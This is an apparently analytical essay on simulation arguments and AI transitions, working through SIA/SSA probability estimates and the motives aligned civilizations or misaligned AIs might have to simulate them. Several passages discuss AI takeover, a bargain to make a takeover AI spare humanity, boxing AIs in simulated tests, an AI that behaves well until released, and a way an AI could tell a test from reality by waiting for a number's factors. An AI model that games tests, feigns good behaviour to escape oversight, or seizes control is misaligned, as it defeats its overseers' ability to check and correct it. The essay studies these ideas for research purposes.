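Thomas leaves open how you arrived at 90% and 10%, and SIA and SSA differ on that step. Suppose your ordinary evidence about computers and motives supports A over B by nine to one, before you consider your own position. Under SIA, learning that you were unsimulated would leave those odds unchanged, so Thomas's figures apply as they stand. Under SSA, it would count heavily against B, since only one person in 101 is unsimulated there. B would drop to about 0.1%, the expected ratio to 0.11, and the odds of being simulated to about one to nine. The theorem holds in both cases, but it doesn't determine which starting credences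 to use.

SSA gives yet another answer if the reference class is widened to include everyone who lives after a transition. Suppose that each aligned outcome leads to a million later people for every transition-era observer in its base transition, while misaligned outcomes lead to none. With both simulation rates at 1,000, simulated transition-era observers make up about 0.11% of the class under H1 and 0.89% under H2. SSA therefore gives H2 a probability of 89%, even though aligned and misaligned successors run simulations at the same rate. This is the doomsday argument applied to AI transitions. The effect disappears if the minds of misaligned AIs count as observers and are as numerous as the later people in aligned outcomes.

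### What happens to hypotheses of frequent extinction

Under a third hypothesis, H3, 90% of transitions leave no successor and the rest divide evenly between aligned and misaligned endings (a = 0.05, m = 0.05, x = 0.9). Each hypothesis has a prior of one third. If both rates are 1,000, S is 900 for H1 and H2 but only 100 for H3, so SIA lowers H3 from 33% to about 5% and splits the remainder equally between H1 and H2. If the rates are 10 and 1,000, H3 still ends at about 5%, while H1 gets 11% and H2 83%.

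SSA barely lowers the probability of H3, which stays at 33%, because even under H3, 100 of every 101 transition-era observers are simulated. SSA substantially lowers a hypothesis's probability only when successors are so rare that simulated people no longer greatly outnumber the others. If 99.9% of transitions left no successor, and the rest divided evenly, S would be 1 at rates of 1,000. Half of all transition-era observers would then be simulated, and SSA would cut the hypothesis from a third to 20%, while SIA would cut it to less than 0.1%.

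SIA's penalty on H3 assumes that every hypothesis has the same number of base transitions. If the numbers differ, SIA weights each hypothesis by S times its number of base transitions, while under SSA that number cancels. If H3 has nine times as many base transitions as H1, both produce the same number of simulated people, and SIA no longer favours either.

Limited resources can remove the penalty too. Suppose that, as in Xu and Shulman's reversal, successors claim nearly all the matter within reach under all three hypotheses, and that aligned and misaligned successors claim it in proportion to their numbers. Then only the mix among successors matters. A ninth of them are misaligned under H1, eight ninths under H2 and half under H3. If misaligned AIs simulate 100 times as many people with the same resources, SIA gives H1 8% and H2 59%, and leaves H3 at exactly its prior of one third.

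Turchin and colleagues point out that other civilizations could simulate us even if humans always die out before they can build the necessary computers. But they regard certain human extinction as a bad sign for other civilizations too, since a cause that always wiped out humans would probably operate elsewhere.

### Outcomes that are neither aligned nor misaligned

The three-way division assumes that somebody clearly wins. A civilization might instead share power with an AI whose values differ from its own, through a bargain that neither side can break. Or its values might shape some regions of space while an AI controls the rest. We can give such cases their own share and simulation rate, which adds another term to S, but then whether our simulators count as aligned may depend on how we label these cases.

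Under H1 with rates of 10 and 1,000, moving 20 points from aligned outcomes to shared control leaves a = 0.6, m = 0.1 and x = 0.1. If the AI partners in the shared outcomes run enough simulations to give those outcomes a rate of 500, S rises from 108 to 206, with 6 from aligned outcomes, 100 from shared ones and 100 from misaligned ones. The share of simulated observers with aligned simulators is then 51% if shared control counts as aligned and 3% if it counts as misaligned.

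## Why would a civilization that kept control of its AI simulate the transition?

The evidence that being simulated provides for or against alignment depends on the two simulation rates, so it matters why anyone would run these simulations and how many they would want. An s_A of 1,000 means 1,000 full reruns per aligned civilization, with everyone in them conscious, or more runs with fewer people in each.

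In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad roughly estimates a 60% chance that large simulated societies with conscious members will become feasible, provided that technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they become feasible, he estimates about a 60% chance that people will deliberately run thousands or more, a 40% chance that people will do so without realizing that the inhabitants are conscious, and a 25% chance that nobody will run them on that scale. The first two outcomes can both happen. These guesses cover simulations of every kind, and only some would show an AI transition.

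### Curiosity and entertainment

Bostrom (2003) imagined later generations simulating their ancestors, or people like them, out of curiosity. Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, predicted that a future society would want large numbers of realistic historical simulations and would overcome the ethical and legal obstacles. When he announced the paper on an academic mailing list, he named nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of AI and backing up civilization in dangerous times as uses for such simulations.

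Most of these reasons call for few simulations. A backup takes a copy or two, and a historian with good records might need only one run. A historian's simulation of ancient Rome adds nothing to s_A, because Romans aren't transition-era observers. Nostalgia could produce many more runs if ordinary people can afford their own.

Jenkins expected simulators to end each simulation at about 2050, when he thought its inhabitants would be widely able to make simulations themselves, in order to avoid simulations within simulations. A simulation that ended then would still include the lead-up to any AI transition that had already begun. But he also expected real people to be using simulation technology by mid-century, when they might not yet know how their own transition would end.

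Entertainment could lead to far more runs, since every player might want a private world. A commenter under the online post *Alignment by default* guessed that entertainment would account for a good part of all detailed simulations, perhaps most, based on how people have used similar technology so far. The post's author thought this much less likely. Games don't need conscious inhabitants, though, and Saad expects most large social simulations to have none, even in futures where simulated minds outnumber humans. Games also don't have to be set in our period. But if an aligned civilization had a billion players with one world each, one world in 1,000 were set during an AI transition, and one in 1,000 of those had a full conscious population, there would still be 1,000 full reruns.

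### Finding out how close things came

A civilization that kept control of its AI might want to know whether it had been lucky. Saad suggests estimating the likelihood of nuclear war by simulating many variations of the 21st century and seeing how often war breaks out. The same method would work for estimating the likelihood of losing control of AI.

This motive justifies only a limited number of runs. If about half of the runs end badly, researchers can estimate that share from 100 runs with a standard error of five percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce the error to half a point. Rare outcomes take more runs to study, since seeing a one-in-a-thousand disaster 100 times takes about 100,000. After that, researchers would learn very little from more runs. They might also be able to use models detailed enough to predict what people do but too simple to be conscious, if such models exist.

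Saad focuses mainly on people who are still in danger. He suggests they could simulate a new technology before building it, to check whether it destroys civilizations by default. Most of the value of such research comes before a transition ends, when the researchers don't yet know whether they will keep control.

### A bargain with AIs that took over

David Matolcsi proposed a motive specific to civilizations that keep control of their AI. His *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) builds on Rolf Nelson's 2007 mailing-list proposal to promise in advance that a future friendly superintelligence will test hostile AIs in simulations.

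Suppose humanity keeps control of its AI and settles many galaxies. It then simulates a large number of societies that are about to build powerful AI, in enough detail that an AI just capable of taking over can't tell the simulation from reality. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. To earn ten planets in the simulators' own world, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes capable enough to work out whether its world is real. If it doesn't meet all these conditions, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

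Suppose an AI has taken over the real Earth and wants as many paperclips as possible. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If its credence that its world is simulated is p, it does better by sparing Earth when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%).

Only a civilization that kept control of its AI could run these simulations and give the planets as rewards. If no base transition ever ended aligned, an AI that knew this would have no reason to hold back. So if we live in a simulation made for this purpose, the aligned share a is greater than zero.

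The share of civilizations that keep control could still be very small. Matolcsi wants enough simulations that an AI would think it much more likely than not that it is in one, so successful civilizations must run more of them if success is rare. Suppose they aim for nine simulated takeovers for every real one, all with the same number of conscious people. Out of 100 base transitions under H1, 80 end aligned and 10 misaligned, so the 80 successful civilizations run 90 simulations between them. Under H2, 10 end aligned and 80 misaligned, so the 10 successful ones run 720. Starting from even odds, SIA then favours H2 by eight to one, a credence of 89%, and SSA gives it 65%. Being simulated is therefore evidence that most civilizations lose control of their AI, even though every simulator in this example kept control.

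A commenter under the post made a related argument that successful civilizations could ask their AI how likely their success had been and run fewer simulations if it had been likely. An AI's chance of being in a simulation would then hardly depend on how hard alignment is. This result depends on simulators aiming for a ratio. If each successful civilization instead runs a fixed number of simulations, say 100, there are 8,000 simulations under H1 and 1,000 under H2, so SIA favours H1 by eight to one.

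The AIs may also be the only transition-era observers the bargain produces. For ethical reasons, Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious, or to be roles played by consenting actors from outside. He would use conscious people only if the AIs could otherwise tell that they were in a simulation, and he would then owe those people an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have existed. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, he would use physical planets surrounded by fake stars. The people on those planets would be living in base reality without knowing that anyone was watching.

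### Would the survivors pay?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose earlier essay Matolcsi was answering, doubts that the survivors would have enough resources to do this, because he expects histories like ours to fail together. 20% confidence in success might mean a 20% chance that nearly all histories continuing from our present succeed and an 80% chance that nearly none do. In the second case, hardly anyone survives to bargain for the rest. Soares illustrates this with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which an event that could go either way goes both ways, in separate branches of reality. If survival required 75 such coin flips to all go right, survivors would occupy one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Even if they traded away all their matter, they would struggle to secure one star for those who failed.

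Matolcsi replies that the payers don't need to have split off from us recently. They could be a human civilization that diverged 200 years ago and handled AI better, as long as an AI could treat proposals made here as evidence of similar proposals there. Soares answers that such distant civilizations would have far more failed civilizations to help. He also argued that they would waste most of their payments because they couldn't tell civilizations that had really died from ones that merely might have existed. He withdrew that argument after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a bet, but he still thinks that if anybody paid to save us, it would more likely be aliens with purposes of their own.

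The successful civilizations may have to offer the AI more than ten planets. An AI that leaves Earth habitable might take longer to start expanding, and Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million. He thinks the successful civilizations could offer one part in ten million, which would more than make up for the loss. Another commenter objected that this estimate leaves out the risk that living humans would build a rival AI or otherwise endanger the takeover.

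The survivors might also be unwilling to carry out the scheme. Matolcsi wants to promise now because he fears that after a million years of safety, his future self would no longer see the point of giving up ten planets. Several commenters replied that nothing we do today can bind people after a transition. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi then settled for a weaker promise, to support the scheme and spend a significant share of his own resources on it if no serious new objection appears.

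Others argued that the number of simulations doesn't matter. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality would value one simulation with a reward of ten million planets as highly as a million simulations with ten planets each. Matolcsi agrees, but thinks the first AI to take over may not reason this way. It might consider only whether it is probably in a simulation, which more runs would make more likely, and splitting the reward among a million runs takes almost no extra resources. Survivors might also be able to predict an AI's choice without simulating anyone, although Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50% chance they would need some sort of simulation. So successful civilizations could keep the bargain by running millions of simulations or none.

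Finally, a civilization that kept control may find it easier to rescue the victims of failed transitions than to bargain with the AIs that killed them. One commenter suggests that friendly AIs simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to die, and move them into the simulators' own world. Until the rescue, these people would experience an ordinary transition, so they would count as transition-era observers. Another commenter considers reviving a particular person from a random file. Each attempt would almost certainly produce somebody else, but if people in all the other branches did the same, each dead person would on average get about one copy somewhere. That would be about one rerun for each lost population, so more failed transitions would mean more reruns. Rescue would then favour H2 under SIA for the same reason that the bargain does.

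### Simulations as tests

Simulators might also build a world to see how an AI behaves in it. Saad discusses "virtual boxing", in which developers confine a possibly dangerous AI to a simulated environment until they know whether it is safe to release. Dunning K., in *The Reverse Basilisk*, imagines an AI that discovers it is in such a test and plans to behave well until its makers let it out. The world outside could be a second test, set up to show how the developers of the first one fare. Because the AI can never be sure it has reached the outermost world, its safest course may be to keep behaving well. The developers being tested would be transition-era observers who believed they were running the experiment.

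A civilization might run these tests before its own transition is over. In a story by Saad set in 2042, governments respond to alarming AI progress by requiring extensive tests in virtual environments, and the test facilities soon hold more AI agents than there are people on Earth. Within months, one company reports that it temporarily lost control of its facility to the agents it was testing. Anyone simulated during those months would have simulators who might still end up aligned, misaligned or extinct.

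Suppose that every civilization runs t test simulations with conscious people, per real transition-era observer, before it knows how its transition will end. These tests add t to every kind of ending, including the ones that leave no successor, so the total becomes

S = t + a × s_A + m × s_M

If tests are the only simulations, S equals t under every hypothesis, and being simulated is no evidence about alignment. If there are other simulations, the tests weaken the evidence they provide. With s_A at 10 and s_M at 1,000, the probability of H2 under SIA was 88%. Adding 1,000 tests per base observer lowers that to 62%, because S is then 1,108 under H1 and 1,801 under H2.

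A commenter under Dunning K.'s post thinks that such tests would be pointless, because anyone intelligent enough to feed a superintelligence false evidence that stays consistent in every detail could learn what they wanted to know by examining the AI's program, or could write a program whose behaviour they already understood. Another commenter replied that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The first commenter answered that good programmers avoid writing programs they can't analyse. But machine-learning developers currently train systems they only partly understand and then test them. Dunning K. also pointed out that nobody has shown that proving an AI benevolent is as easy as building a convincing world for it. And an AI that has never seen the real world might accept a crude simulation.

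Developers with today's technology might still have trouble fooling an AI. It could wait to turn on them until it saw the factors of a certain very large number, which they couldn't compute and so couldn't plant in a test. A mature civilization could supply the factors, but it has already kept control of its own AI and would need some other reason to test one, such as Matolcsi's bargain. So the developers who most need these tests are probably the least able to make them convincing.

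Learning that we were in a test wouldn't tell us what the testers wanted. In the discussion of *Alignment by default*, the post's author argued that testers would most plausibly want to know whether an AI spares its makers. A commenter replied that the testers might equally be rating the AI on efficiency, or that a stronger AI might be running the test to find the best way to get rid of humanity.

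### Reasons to abstain

A civilization that still holds its own values may think it wrong to run these simulations, because a faithful copy of our history contains a great deal of pain. The philosopher David Pearce argues that we have a strong duty to abolish suffering in all sentient life. *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, published by the technology think tank IEET, treats his view as a weak point in Bostrom's argument, since descendants who had abolished suffering would be unlikely to want to recreate it. HedWeb's *Objections*, on Pearce's own website, includes the objection that if we live in an ancestor simulation, our descendants either never abolished suffering or brought it back.

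Bostrom doubts that the moral case against simulating people is so clear, because from our point of view creating a human race isn't obviously immoral, and we tend to think it very good that ours exists. Matolcsi's rule that simulated people must end up glad to have lived is a possible compromise, which would allow simulations as long as their makers looked after everyone in them. Moral objections also wouldn't prevent simulations whose makers don't realize that the inhabitants are conscious, and Saad thinks there is a substantial chance of such simulations.

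A civilization might also abstain for fear of being shut down, a reason *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* takes from Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. This fear would deter a misaligned AI as much as an aligned civilization, whereas moral objections would mostly lower s_A.

A moral ban, like the lack of interest in running simulations that Bostrom's trilemma describes, would have to hold almost everywhere to keep s_A low. If 99 aligned civilizations in 100 ban simulations permanently and the other runs a million full reruns, s_A is still 10,000. For s_A to fall below one, fewer than one aligned civilization in a million could run that many. Each ban would also have to last, and a single planet-sized computer would be enough to break it. If the chance that somebody breaks it is only one in a million each year, the chance that it survives ten million years is about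 0.005%.

Saad estimates only about a 5% chance that humans would universally enforce a ban on conscious simulations if they became feasible. But a civilization that controls a superintelligent AI might enforce a ban much more reliably than any present government could. Matolcsi hopes for a future in which different groups can still act on their own values, because the bargain needs only a small faction willing to spend resources on it. In such a future, a small faction could also run simulations that nearly everyone else thought wrong.

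## Why would a misaligned AI simulate the transition?

An AI that has taken over from its makers may have no moral objection to simulating a painful history, but it still needs a reason, because watching people build AI doesn't itself achieve a goal such as making paperclips. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin propose that it would run such simulations to find out which other AIs it is going to meet.

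### Forecasting the neighbours

Suppose an AI has escaped control and is spreading from galaxy to galaxy. Other AIs are probably spreading too, and it expects to run into some. Knowing what they wanted would help it decide how much of its resources to put into weapons. Two AIs that could infer each other's values might also avoid some wars and start trading before they met.

There are too many possible AIs to list, so Miller and Turchin argue that the simulator should start with the species that build them, because evolution can produce a far smaller range of minds. It simulates many of these species until each creates a superintelligence, and records what kind each one creates. If 700 out of 1,000 runs ended with an AI that seized everything within reach, 200 with one that preferred to trade and 100 with one that served its makers, the simulator would expect about 70% of its rivals to be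 the kind that seizes everything.

Simulating the transition that produced an AI matters more if that AI started earlier, because it will have claimed more space and the simulator is more likely to meet it. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, an AI that set out twice as long ago at the same constant speed holds eight times the volume. Miller and Turchin therefore expect more simulations of civilizations that arose early in the universe's history, and offer this as an explanation of why we seem to be early ourselves.

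The simulator wants to save most of its resources for its real goal, so on this view most of the cosmos and most of human history are probably fake, and many apparent people might not be conscious. The simulator might also avoid running the new superintelligence at all. Miller and Turchin suggest that a simulated superintelligence could do harm in the real universe, and that similar AIs outside the simulation might regard simulating one as a hostile act. It would be safer to simulate the makers and infer how their AI would behave.

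This last suggestion is a problem for the argument. If the simulator can work out how a superintelligence would behave without running it, the simulator might be able to do the same for the much simpler creatures who built the superintelligence.

The third of the four premises listed earlier matters most, because it is the only one that gives anyone a reason to run simulations. Miller and Turchin base it on "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and security, because these help with almost any goal. Learning about rivals is plausibly one of those aims.

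The third premise is only that a paperclip maximizer will devote significant resources to inferring what other superintelligences it will meet. The conclusion also requires that the AI will do this by running simulations, that the simulations will contain conscious people, that there will be many of them, and that each run uses few resources. In a comment under the post, one of the authors admitted that they should have stated the last assumption, and compared a simulation to the long-range bombers that the US sent to photograph Japan during the Second World War.

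### Tallinn's tree and Miles's post

The idea is older than the post. In *Why Now?*, a cartoon talk for the Singularity Summit, Jaan Tallinn (2012), an investor who helped launch Skype, suggested a friendlier reason for superintelligences to simulate each other's origins. He wanted to explain why we find ourselves living just before what may be the most important event in the universe's history.

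He supposes that superintelligences want to find and talk to each other. Light is very slow for minds that think so fast, and it can't reach them at all from distant parts of a big enough multiverse. But if physics is computable, a distant superintelligence is itself the product of a computation, so another one could run the same computation locally and talk to the copy. If both did this accurately, the result might be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

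The superintelligence doesn't know in advance whom to simulate, so it tries many possible partners and keeps the interesting ones. To avoid computing a shared past twice, it uses a tree search. It simulates one history to the end, backs up a step, changes something and runs forward again, then backs up two steps, and so on. Tallinn points out that the number of simulated moments then rises exponentially as the creation of a superintelligence approaches.

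If a simulated century splits in two at the start of each decade, there are two versions of the first decade, four of the second and 1,024 of the tenth. Each version of the tenth leads to a different AI. The total is 2,046 simulated decades, compared with 10,240 if the simulator ran 1,024 separate centuries. Splitting takes a fifth of the computing power, and half of the simulated decades are versions of the last one.

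The crowding becomes extreme if the tree splits faster. With a split every month, the last month would have about 10¹⁸ times as many versions as a month five years earlier. More than 90% of the people in such a tree live in its last four months, so each year we wait for superintelligence is evidence against our being in one. A tree that splits every few decades avoids this problem. The crowding also doesn't raise the count for people who already know roughly where they are in history, because they should count only the simulations of their own period.

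Robin Hanson spoke just before Tallinn at the Summit, and the two expanded their talks for a three-hour session in London. In *Em Econ, London Style*, Hanson announced Tallinn's subject as the "incredible coincidence" of being born just decades before a singularity.

Tallinn says in his talk that an intelligence explosion could turn out wonderfully for us or kill us, and a superintelligence might want someone to talk to in either case. His argument therefore doesn't require the simulators to have escaped their makers' control.

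Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, came closer to Miller and Turchin's version in a January 2025 post on X, which he later described as "a lot like" theirs. He calls the idea a big pile of speculation that he doesn't take very seriously, but says that if he is being simulated, most simulations of him are probably of this kind. One of them later quoted this line back to him.

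Miles, the commenter who objected that aligned AIs would also want to know their neighbours, adds that a simulator would run these histories because it's hard to know the answer beforehand. If so, the simulator doesn't know how often civilizations lose control of AI, or at least not as precisely as it would like, so its decision to run the simulation can't reflect that frequency.

### What would the answer be worth?

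Information about rivals is useful to an AI only if it could change what the AI does. Suppose an AI would use 5% of its resources to defend itself, and would lose 20% if it met a hostile rival undefended. It is certain to meet one rival, and thinks it equally likely that 10% or 50% of AIs are hostile.

Without more information, the chance of a hostile rival is 30%, so staying undefended has an expected loss of 6%, and the AI uses 5% of its resources for defence instead. If simulations could tell it the true figure, it would stay undefended when 10% of rivals are hostile, with an expected loss of 2%, and still use 5% for defence when half are. Its average loss, including the resources used for defence, would fall from 5% to 3.5%, so the information is worth 1.5% of everything it owns. For an AI with 1,000 galaxies, that is 15 galaxies, enough to run an almost unlimited number of simulations.

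But this AI wouldn't need many simulations, since thirty would nearly always be enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 50%. In a reply to a comment under *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, one of its authors imagines a simulator running "trillions upon trillions" of simulations, but an AI would need that many only to answer a much more detailed question. If it wanted separate forecasts for a million kinds of species at 1,000 different starting dates, with 1,000 runs for each combination, it would need a trillion runs. Only about a million of those would involve a species like ours.

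A computer with the mass of a large planet would finish a trillion runs in about 12 days. This assumes each run takes 10³⁶ operations, the top of Bostrom's estimate for simulating the whole mental history of humankind.

The example also shows how the argument could fail. Miller and Turchin concede that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that a paperclip maximizer will almost certainly never meet another superintelligence. But the argument can fail even if a meeting is much more likely than that. If the AI in our example had a 40% chance of meeting a rival, its expected loss from staying undefended would be at most 4%, even if half of all AIs were hostile. It would never give up 5% for defence, so the simulations would be worthless to it.

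Whether expanding AIs have neighbours depends on the Great Filter. As we saw, SIA favours a universe with at least about one expanding civilization for each region that such a civilization could reach, so meetings should be common. Without SIA, and with an early filter, an AI might expect to be alone. It might still want to cooperate with AIs it can never meet, if each can predict what the other will do and act accordingly, which is called acausal trade. Tallinn's superintelligences have a similar interest, so the objection doesn't defeat his version.

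Miller and Turchin also allow that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to each other. Perhaps every AI capable of crossing space would arm itself to the same degree and agree to the same borders, whatever it wanted. An AI would then learn nothing useful about war by simulating its makers. Simulations could still help it trade, because it would need to know what the other side values, such as paperclips or happy whales, and it couldn't work that out from game theory alone.

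A related objection is that an AI might change too much for its origins to matter. One commenter compares the project to studying human psychology through our single-celled ancestors, and thinks an AI expecting a war would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory. The objection depends on whether AIs keep their original goals. Unlike single-celled organisms, which had no plans for their descendants, an AI that wants paperclips has a strong reason to make sure its later versions want them too. If most AIs succeed in this, their values a billion years later could still depend on the people who built them.

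Another commenter thinks we aren't clever enough to invent an AI that the simulators haven't already seen or thought of. That may be true, but the simulator in Miller and Turchin's argument is trying to learn how common each AI design is, which it might not know even if it knew every possible design.

### Cheaper ways of finding out

Even if the answer is valuable, a paperclip maximizer would try to get it with as few resources as possible. One commenter points out that engineers don't simulate cars and aeroplanes molecule by molecule, because broad regularities let them save many orders of magnitude in computing power. If the goal is only to find out roughly what kind of AI humans would create, simulating the Earth down to the butterflies seems wasteful. The same resources could run many more simplified simulations, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. Miller and Turchin list this possibility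 among the reasons they might be wrong, along with the possibility that the AI could estimate the distribution without simulations.

Defenders reply that our world may leave out most physical detail too, as in Bostrom's estimate. Nearly all the computing would then go into simulating brains, since the simulator wants to know what people would decide. A commenter who found the post convincing guesses that 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations per second might reproduce a brain's decisions well enough. The commenter also suggests that the simulator could run only the key decision-makers in full.

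At 10¹⁴ operations per second for each brain, a 30-year run with eight billion fully simulated people takes about 8 × 10³² operations. A run with 10,000 such people takes about 10²⁷, or 800,000 times less. If the AI wants a fixed number of runs, simulating fewer people fully also cuts the number of conscious people by a factor of 800,000, which lowers s_M. But if it sets aside a fixed amount of computing power, it will use what it saves for more runs, so the total number of conscious people stays the same and s_M doesn't fall.

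The more damaging possibility is that an AI could make good predictions without simulating conscious people. Pollsters predict elections without simulating voters, and a superintelligence would presumably have much better statistical models. It is unclear whether such models could predict something as rare and complicated as the design of a civilization's first superintelligence. A few people's decisions in an unfamiliar situation might determine that design, and the only reliable way to predict those decisions might be to simulate their brains closely. If a mind depends on the computations that a brain performs, as Bostrom assumes, the simulated people would probably be conscious.

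An AI could also combine the two methods, using simple models for most of the work and running some detailed histories to check that the models are accurate. Suppose it ran a trillion simple models and 1,000 detailed histories. Nobody in the simple models has any experiences, so any simulated person who wonders about being simulated would be in one of the detailed histories. A commenter under the letter to the paperclip maximizer similarly suggests that most human experience may occur in wasteful simulations that compute every step in detail. Simple models could therefore replace nearly all the simulations a misaligned AI would otherwise run and still leave s_M at 1,000, the figure in our earlier tables. It falls to zero only if the AI doesn't check its simple models in this way.

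### Simpler motives

Some proposed reasons don't involve rivals. An AI might be curious about the people who made it, as we are curious about how life began even though we are far more complicated than the first cells. Tallinn finds it hard to believe that "biological or artificial descendants" would all suddenly lose interest in the history of the universe, since human scientists run more and more simulations of it. He adds that in a computable universe, a superintelligence might have to simulate things to predict and plan.

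*Why we are almost certainly not in a computer simulation* (2021) argues that anyone able to simulate our universe would already have gone through their own singularity and could make themselves almost arbitrarily intelligent in almost no time. They would then lose interest in us almost immediately. The paper also assumes that a simulation would need an enormous amount of energy, but Bostrom's estimate contradicts this unless the simulators compute all the physics. Boredom is a stronger objection to curiosity as a motive than to defence, because an AI that finds humans dull could still need to know what the AI they build would want.

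A few good runs might also be enough to satisfy an AI's curiosity, as with historians in aligned civilizations. An AI that wants only paperclips wouldn't value learning about its makers for its own sake, although other misaligned AIs might.

Commenters under *Our Reality* suggest many other purposes. Simulators might be breeding new minds for jobs that need independent workers, testing a product on us, or looking back on their origins shortly before the universe runs down. One commenter thinks an unaligned AI might use simulated people for blackmail, presumably by threatening to hurt them unless somebody who cares about them gives in. Another prefers the idea that a civilization trying to solve philosophy would simulate other civilizations in isolation, in case its own ideas are attractive but wrong, and later compare their conclusions with its own. A misaligned AI could have the same motive,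 since its goals might depend on philosophical questions it hasn't answered.

The letter to the paperclip maximizer suggests more uses for humans, including practice in negotiating with unfamiliar minds and searching the AI's plans for weaknesses. It presents these as reasons to let an existing simulation continue and to make the people in it more intelligent. They are weaker reasons to start one, because an AI that wanted negotiators or critics could create them directly, without simulating a childhood, a history or a planet for them.

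### Without a moral brake

A misaligned AI that doesn't care about suffering has one fewer reason not to simulate the transition, whatever its purpose. A civilization that keeps control of its AI may ban conscious simulations, or use extra resources to keep the inhabitants unconscious, as Matolcsi would prefer. An indifferent AI would do neither. Miller and Turchin regard the suffering in our world as consistent with this kind of simulator.

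Indifference doesn't give the AI any reason to create conscious people, though. An indifferent AI will run whichever adequate model of a human decision takes the least compute, whether or not that model is conscious, so its simulations contain people like us only as a by-product. A misaligned AI might also care about suffering, because we have defined misalignment only as having values that differ from its makers'. An AI with alien goals and a strong dislike of pain would face the same moral objection to these simulations as a kind civilization would.

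### Better things to do

One critic of simulation arguments doubts that a superintelligence would bother to simulate us, whether or not it had escaped control. On this view, the simulation would have to be useful, and there would have to be no better way to achieve the same thing with the same resources. An AI could plan its wars or alliances directly. If it cared about experiences, it could fill its computers with bliss instead of reproducing the mundane parts of human life. Nor would enormous resources make a pointless activity attractive, just as the critic wouldn't arrange thousands of stones into prime-numbered piles however rich he became.

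The comparison with the stones works for curiosity, and for any motive that amounts to the AI having resources to spare. It works less well for studying rivals, which serves whatever the AI already wants. In the defence example, the AI ran simulations because they saved it 15 galaxies. The objection is strongest when combined with the one about methods that use fewer resources. A superintelligence that can forecast its neighbours by thinking hard for a second has no use for a simulated Earth, and we can't rule out that every superintelligence is that capable.

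Bostrom's observation that a few enthusiasts would be enough applies less well here than to aligned civilizations, because an AI that controls everything after a takeover may have no factions. If it decides that simulations are a waste, there will be none in its territory. Other AIs could decide differently, and if only one in a million ran a trillion simulations, s_M would still be a million. But superintelligences studying the same problem might well reach the same answer, in which case either nearly all of them simulate the transition or nearly none do, and we don't know which.

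SIA and SSA treat that uncertainty very differently. Suppose you give a 90% chance that the critic is right and misaligned AIs never run these simulations, and a 10% chance that they run them at a rate of 1,000. Suppose also that aligned civilizations run them at a rate of 10 in either case, and that 45% of base transitions end in alignment and 45% in misalignment. S is then 4.5 if the critic is right and 454.5 if he is wrong. If you suppose that you are simulated, your credence that misaligned AIs run simulations rises from 10% to about 92% under SIA, but only to about 12% under SSA with transition-era observers as the reference class.

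## Which kind of simulator is likely to be more common?

A strong motive with one planet's computers behind it could produce fewer simulations than a weak motive backed by a thousand galaxies. To compare the two kinds of simulator, we have to split the simulation rate into parts. Let R be the number of operations that an average outcome of one kind can perform over its whole future. Let φ be the share of those operations that goes to transition simulations with conscious inhabitants, and C the number needed to simulate as many people as lived through the base transition. Then

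s = R × φ / C

A 30-year run with eight billion fully simulated people needs about 8 × 10³² operations. Bostrom's planet-sized computer performs about 3 × 10⁵⁵ in a million years. A successor that owned only this computer, and used a billionth of its computing on such runs over that time, would have a simulation rate of about 40 trillion. To bring the rate down to one, it would have to use less than one part in 10²².

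Rates are therefore likely to be enormous unless the share is practically zero. But the evidence about alignment depends mainly on how the two rates compare:

s_M / s_A = (R_M / R_A) × (φ_M / φ_A) × (C_A / C_M)

A misaligned AI would simulate people at the same rate as an aligned civilization if it had twice the resources, devoted a tenth as large a share of them to simulations, and used a fifth as much per simulated person.

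### Resources, share and cost

An escaped AI might start settling other galaxies at once, while a civilization that kept control might first spend a long time deciding what it wanted. By Ord's figure, each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so a million years of deliberation would lose only about 0.02% of it. Declining to expand would matter much more. If nine in ten aligned civilizations stayed at their home star, R_A would fall to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Some AIs might stay home too, but any AI whose goal calls for as much of something as possible would have a reason to leave.

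The share of resources that each kind of successor would spend on simulations is harder to compare. One objection to the simulation argument is that simulating history may take very few resources, but so would astronomically many other things, and a successor with finite resources will do only a few of them. This applies to both kinds of successor, but more strongly to an AI with a single goal, which simulates only to learn something and stops when what it would learn from another run is no longer worth the resources. A civilization might value some simulations for their own sake, in which case it would have no such stopping point.

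One example is resurrection. Turchin and colleagues describe a superintelligence that reruns the past from whatever records people left, to bring back the dead. Each person relives their original life and then wakes up in a better world. Turchin and colleagues think one careful rerun could be enough, with random details filling the gaps in the records. The blogger Philosophy Bear, who connects the idea to the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov's view that the living should raise everyone who had ever died, expects that incomplete records would require a vast number of attempts.

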